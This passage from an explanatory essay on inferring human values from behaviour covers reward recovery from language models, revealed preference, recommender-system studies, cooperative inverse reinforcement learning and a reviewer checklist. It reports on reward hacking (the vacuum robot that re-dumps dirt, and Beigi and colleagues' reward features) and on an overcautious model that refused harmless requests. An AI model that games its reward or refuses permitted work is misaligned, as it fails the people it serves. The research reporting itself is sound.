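All five answers share the same Z(x), so it cancels, leaving a normalising sum with five terms. With one earlier answer instead of four, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the researchers know which model wrote each one.

They tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both rewards favoured the same answer in 84–88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the models trained on the true ones, where 50% would mean no difference. The recovered rewards did much better than the fixed reward in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, but the test was also easier. The new models started from the same earlier model and used the same training settings,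 so their answers were unlikely to differ much from those used to fit the reward.

Some of the ambiguity that affects road models is harmless for text. The dynamics of text never change within an answer, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. Answers that both models rarely write are a greater risk, because the data provide little information about their rewards and a new model may learn to produce them.

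If the aim is only to copy the trained model, direct preference optimisation on the same answers does slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% compared with 48.1%. A separate reward is useful because researchers can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into thousands of simpler features and looked for those behind "reward hacking", in which a model scores highly without giving better answers. In one test, they retrained a model that had become too cautious, adding a penalty on the suspect features. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. They needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to find these features, so the method is better at tracing a known fault than at discovering a new one.

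## Judging whether observed choices reveal a person's values

A person, unlike a language model, has no training reward that an analyst can compare with the inferred one. Even with the right behavioural model and enough data to single out one reward, the analyst would find the reward that best explains what the person does, which may differ from what the person values. This difference matters most when an assistant will act on the inferred reward.

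### Why learn values from behaviour

The main argument for using behaviour is that people cannot always write their objectives down. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that designers must build machines that respond to our values, whatever they are, because we cannot necessarily articulate them. Objectives that people do write down can fail even in simple cases. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

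Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell contends that this uncertainty will keep machines safe because they will need to seek guidance from people.

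Behaviour is also plentiful, and it can show trade-offs that people do not put into words. A commuter may say that time matters more than money, then regularly refuse to pay a £2 toll that would save ten minutes. If the routes differ only in time and toll, the commuter values an hour at less than £12. Ng and Russell had a further reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

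### Revealed preference

Economists have long inferred "revealed preferences" from people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning to this tradition. The tradition's mathematical support comes from representation theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, some utility function represents them, and the person chooses as if maximising its expected value.

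The theorems do not show that a higher number means the person is better off. The economist Amartya Sen argued in a 1977 essay, *Rational Fools*, that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing an option they believe is worse for them than another. A commuter might avoid the road past a school because it seems the decent thing to do, although the detour is unpleasant. A reward fitted to the commuter's routes would include a penalty for passing the school, but the routes would be the same if the commuter disliked the traffic there.

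One reply is that commitments are values too, so the reward should include them. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to know everything the commuter acts on. But a reward that includes commitments no longer measures how well the commuter's life is going, and adding such rewards across people would not give their total welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore separate preferences about one's own welfare from judgements that take everything into account.

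### Temptation

A harder objection is that people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. The guest might have welcomed a refill if the bowl had held salad.

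Their model applies this to a person scrolling through posts. The person has an impulsive self and a long-run self. After each post, the long-run self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the post appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay. Each post is worth v on average while the long-run self still wants more and nothing afterwards, and it always takes up time worth W. For someone who opens the site, these assumptions give

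average posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the person wanted, and the second covers those seen on impulse afterwards. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Still wants more (q) | Continues on impulse (p) | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
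| 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

The third and fourth rows have the same average session length, but the benefit is seven times as large in the fourth. A site that judges its changes by session length cannot tell the two apart. In the last row, the long-run self expects a loss and never opens the site. A site that kept making its posts harder to resist would see sessions lengthen steadily until the person suddenly quit. The site in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour.

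The model treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this perspective rather than deriving it from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Three studies measured the gap between online behaviour and stated wishes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicting what each user would engage with. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one, without knowing which set it came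 from.

Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. If time spent reveals what people want, users should have clearly preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological one. They preferred it by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24.

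Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so posts by the user's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. People's stated wishes can therefore have defects too. However, the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so users had few civil posts from their opponents to choose from.

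In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a system acts on people's actual or ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained a separate model to predict each answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles, and most then received a recommendation from one of the two models. The table compares results for participants for whom the models disagreed, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

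| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen to, so the later ratings do not come only from willing readers. The experiment is good evidence that the articles people click on and enjoy more can differ from those they judge more beneficial. It is weaker evidence that the second group was better off, because the ratings followed a single article and people may feel that they ought to benefit from one on personal finance. Economists have often trusted choices over statements for similar reasons, since people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear.

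Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that the gap depends on the kind of behaviour. They asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people chose to follow matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the feed algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15. The table splits the results by party:

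| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| The user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| The algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies were only 6.8% of these actions, but X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data cover only 961 individual actions by 149 people. A second study largely replicated the main results, although the correlation for Republicans became slightly positive.

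If this explanation is right, people who reply to objectionable posts may be acting on their values by arguing, and the algorithm errs by treating the reply as a request for more. The objection from temptation and impulse therefore rules out treating all behaviour alike, but not learning from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour treating biases as sensible uses of limited thinking time, which would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought.

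### Values that do not fit a single reward

Even careful choices may not come from a single scale of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equally good.

The exponential rule cannot represent a person who is unable to compare two options. If someone choosing between a freer country and a safer one picks each half the time, the rule gives both the same score. Adding a small sum of money to one option should then make the person choose it more often. But someone who cannot compare freedom with security may be unmoved by the money. The analyst would then fit a weight of zero to money, although the person cares about it in every other decision.

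Values also change. Suppose the commuter has a weight of −0.6 per minute before having a child and −0.1 afterwards, because they don't mind a slower drive past the nursery. An analyst who pools equal numbers of trips from the two periods gets a weight of about −0.31, which fits neither period. Splitting the data by period would reveal the change, but it wouldn't determine which weight an assistant should use when planning the commuter's next ten years.

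A common reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what the person would want with more knowledge and reflection. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but not when neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed, as when someone takes up a new way of life. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed to a more troubling case, in which people adapt their preferences to what is available. Someone who could never afford a holiday may stop wanting one, and an assistant that learned from this person's choices would never suggest saving for one. An assistant that serves only current preferences may also change them, since the new preferences can be easier to satisfy.

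Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade one consideration against another. For wider uses, they suggest keeping several rewards separate, or giving each option a range of values instead of one number. Both approaches can leave some options unranked and are harder to learn. An analyst who allowed every possible pattern of preferences would have no basis for predicting a new choice.

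### Serving a reward without adopting it

An inferred reward describes what the person wants, and a robot built to assist that person should not adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. An ordinary imitator would take over that reward and seek coffee for itself, but an assistant's objective should be to get the person what they want.

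This flaw is easy to fix mathematically, but the assistant still needs limits. People sometimes want to hurt others, and an assistant shouldn't help them just because it has inferred that wish correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers aim for the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. Such an assistant would learn what the user prefers but refuse to harm other people. It would leave a hard choice, such as whether to emigrate, to the user, and help them make an informed decision. They argue that the people who judge language models' answers already apply such standards, since they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. The proposal leaves part of the problem unsolved, because someone must still decide what good assistance is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to do this collectively.

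### The problem with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes an idealised version of the problem, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The analyst has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

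The table would list what the short-sighted diner would do at every distance from the café and how the diner would answer every question, including "Do you wish you had gone to the café?" But it would not show which entries are mistakes. If the diner eats the snack and then says the meal would have been better, the analyst must still decide whether the choice or the remark was the error.

Christiano argues that deciding which behaviour to discard as error is the central problem whenever a machine is supposed to do better than people. A perfectly accurate model of a person would only let the machine imitate that person, errors included. To improve on the person, the machine needs to know which behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy does not help with that. Christiano expects a full account of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what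 the brain is optimising would not help either, because the answer is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not what anybody means by their values.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. The exception does not cover designing a city or running a company. This fits the evidence from route choice, where most drivers would agree that a missed turning was a mistake. People do not agree on whether it was a mistake for a city to grow denser than its residents say they wanted.

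### When the person is trying to teach

So far the person has acted as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding these as separate goals.

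In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever θ was above ½. The robot would infer that θ was somewhere between ½ and 1, averaging ¾, and make 90 paperclips. If θ is really 0.51, these are worth 45.9 points, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, which costs 0.02 points now and persuades the robot to do the same. In general, one of each is the better choice for a human who slightly prefers paperclips if

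1 + 50 ≥ 2θ + 90θ, or θ ≤ 51/92

The same reasoning applies to staples, so the human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The example shows that behaving as if nobody is watching can be the wrong way to teach. The benefit is small here, with the average total rising from 69.0 points to 69.3, because only 11% of possible humans change their behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid, with a robot that used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher chose a path that earned a good reward and had features close to the averages the robot's model predicted under the true reward. In an example with two good areas, the teacher visited both. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the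 robot lost less reward after learning from the teacher than from the expert. Teaching worked best when the robot's model assumed the human was moderately consistent, rather than random or perfect.

The teachers were computer programs that knew how the robot learned. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that a human teacher would have to consider how the robot learns as well as the task, and that exact solutions are hard to obtain in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had reduced the game to a planning problem for one agent, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. This planning problem is much easier than a general two-player problem but still very demanding. They acknowledged that the reduction assumes both players can follow a policy agreed in advance, which they called clearly infeasible with real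 people.

The game also assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes, so it can help people convey a preference they already have but not one they are still forming. Teaching can also make ordinary observation less reliable, because some people who know that a system learns from their clicks will click strategically. An analyst who assumes they are just choosing what they like will misread their preferences.

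### What a reviewer should check

Skalse and Abate distinguish between using a reward to imitate someone and using it to understand their motives. A reviewer should begin by asking which of these the analyst claims to have done. Accurate predictions are enough to support the first claim. Before calling the reward someone's values, the analyst should also do the following:

1. List the actions used in the fit and the alternatives the person knew about. Fit deliberate actions, such as following an account, separately from quick ones, such as replying, and report whether the weights agree.
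2. Report the range of rewards that fit about as well as the best one, and check whether they recommend the same actions where someone will use them, since agreement in the original environment is not enough.
3. Repeat the fit with other plausible behavioural models, such as a steeper discount, and report every recommendation that changes.
4. Predict in advance what the person will do after a real change, such as a road closure, then compare the prediction with what happens.
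5. Ask the person what they want before they choose and whether they were glad afterwards. If the answers conflict with the reward, state which one the assistant will follow and defend that choice as a value judgement.
6. Fit separate periods and settings separately, and let the person answer that two options cannot be compared.
7. Find out whether the person knew that a system was learning from them, and whether this changed what they did.
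8. Show the person what an assistant would do with the reward, including in situations unlike those in the record, and let them reject the plan before the assistant carries it out.

A wrong reward is least likely to pass the fourth check by luck, but a reward that includes the person's temptations could still pass it. The fifth and eighth checks are therefore necessary even when the predictions are excellent.
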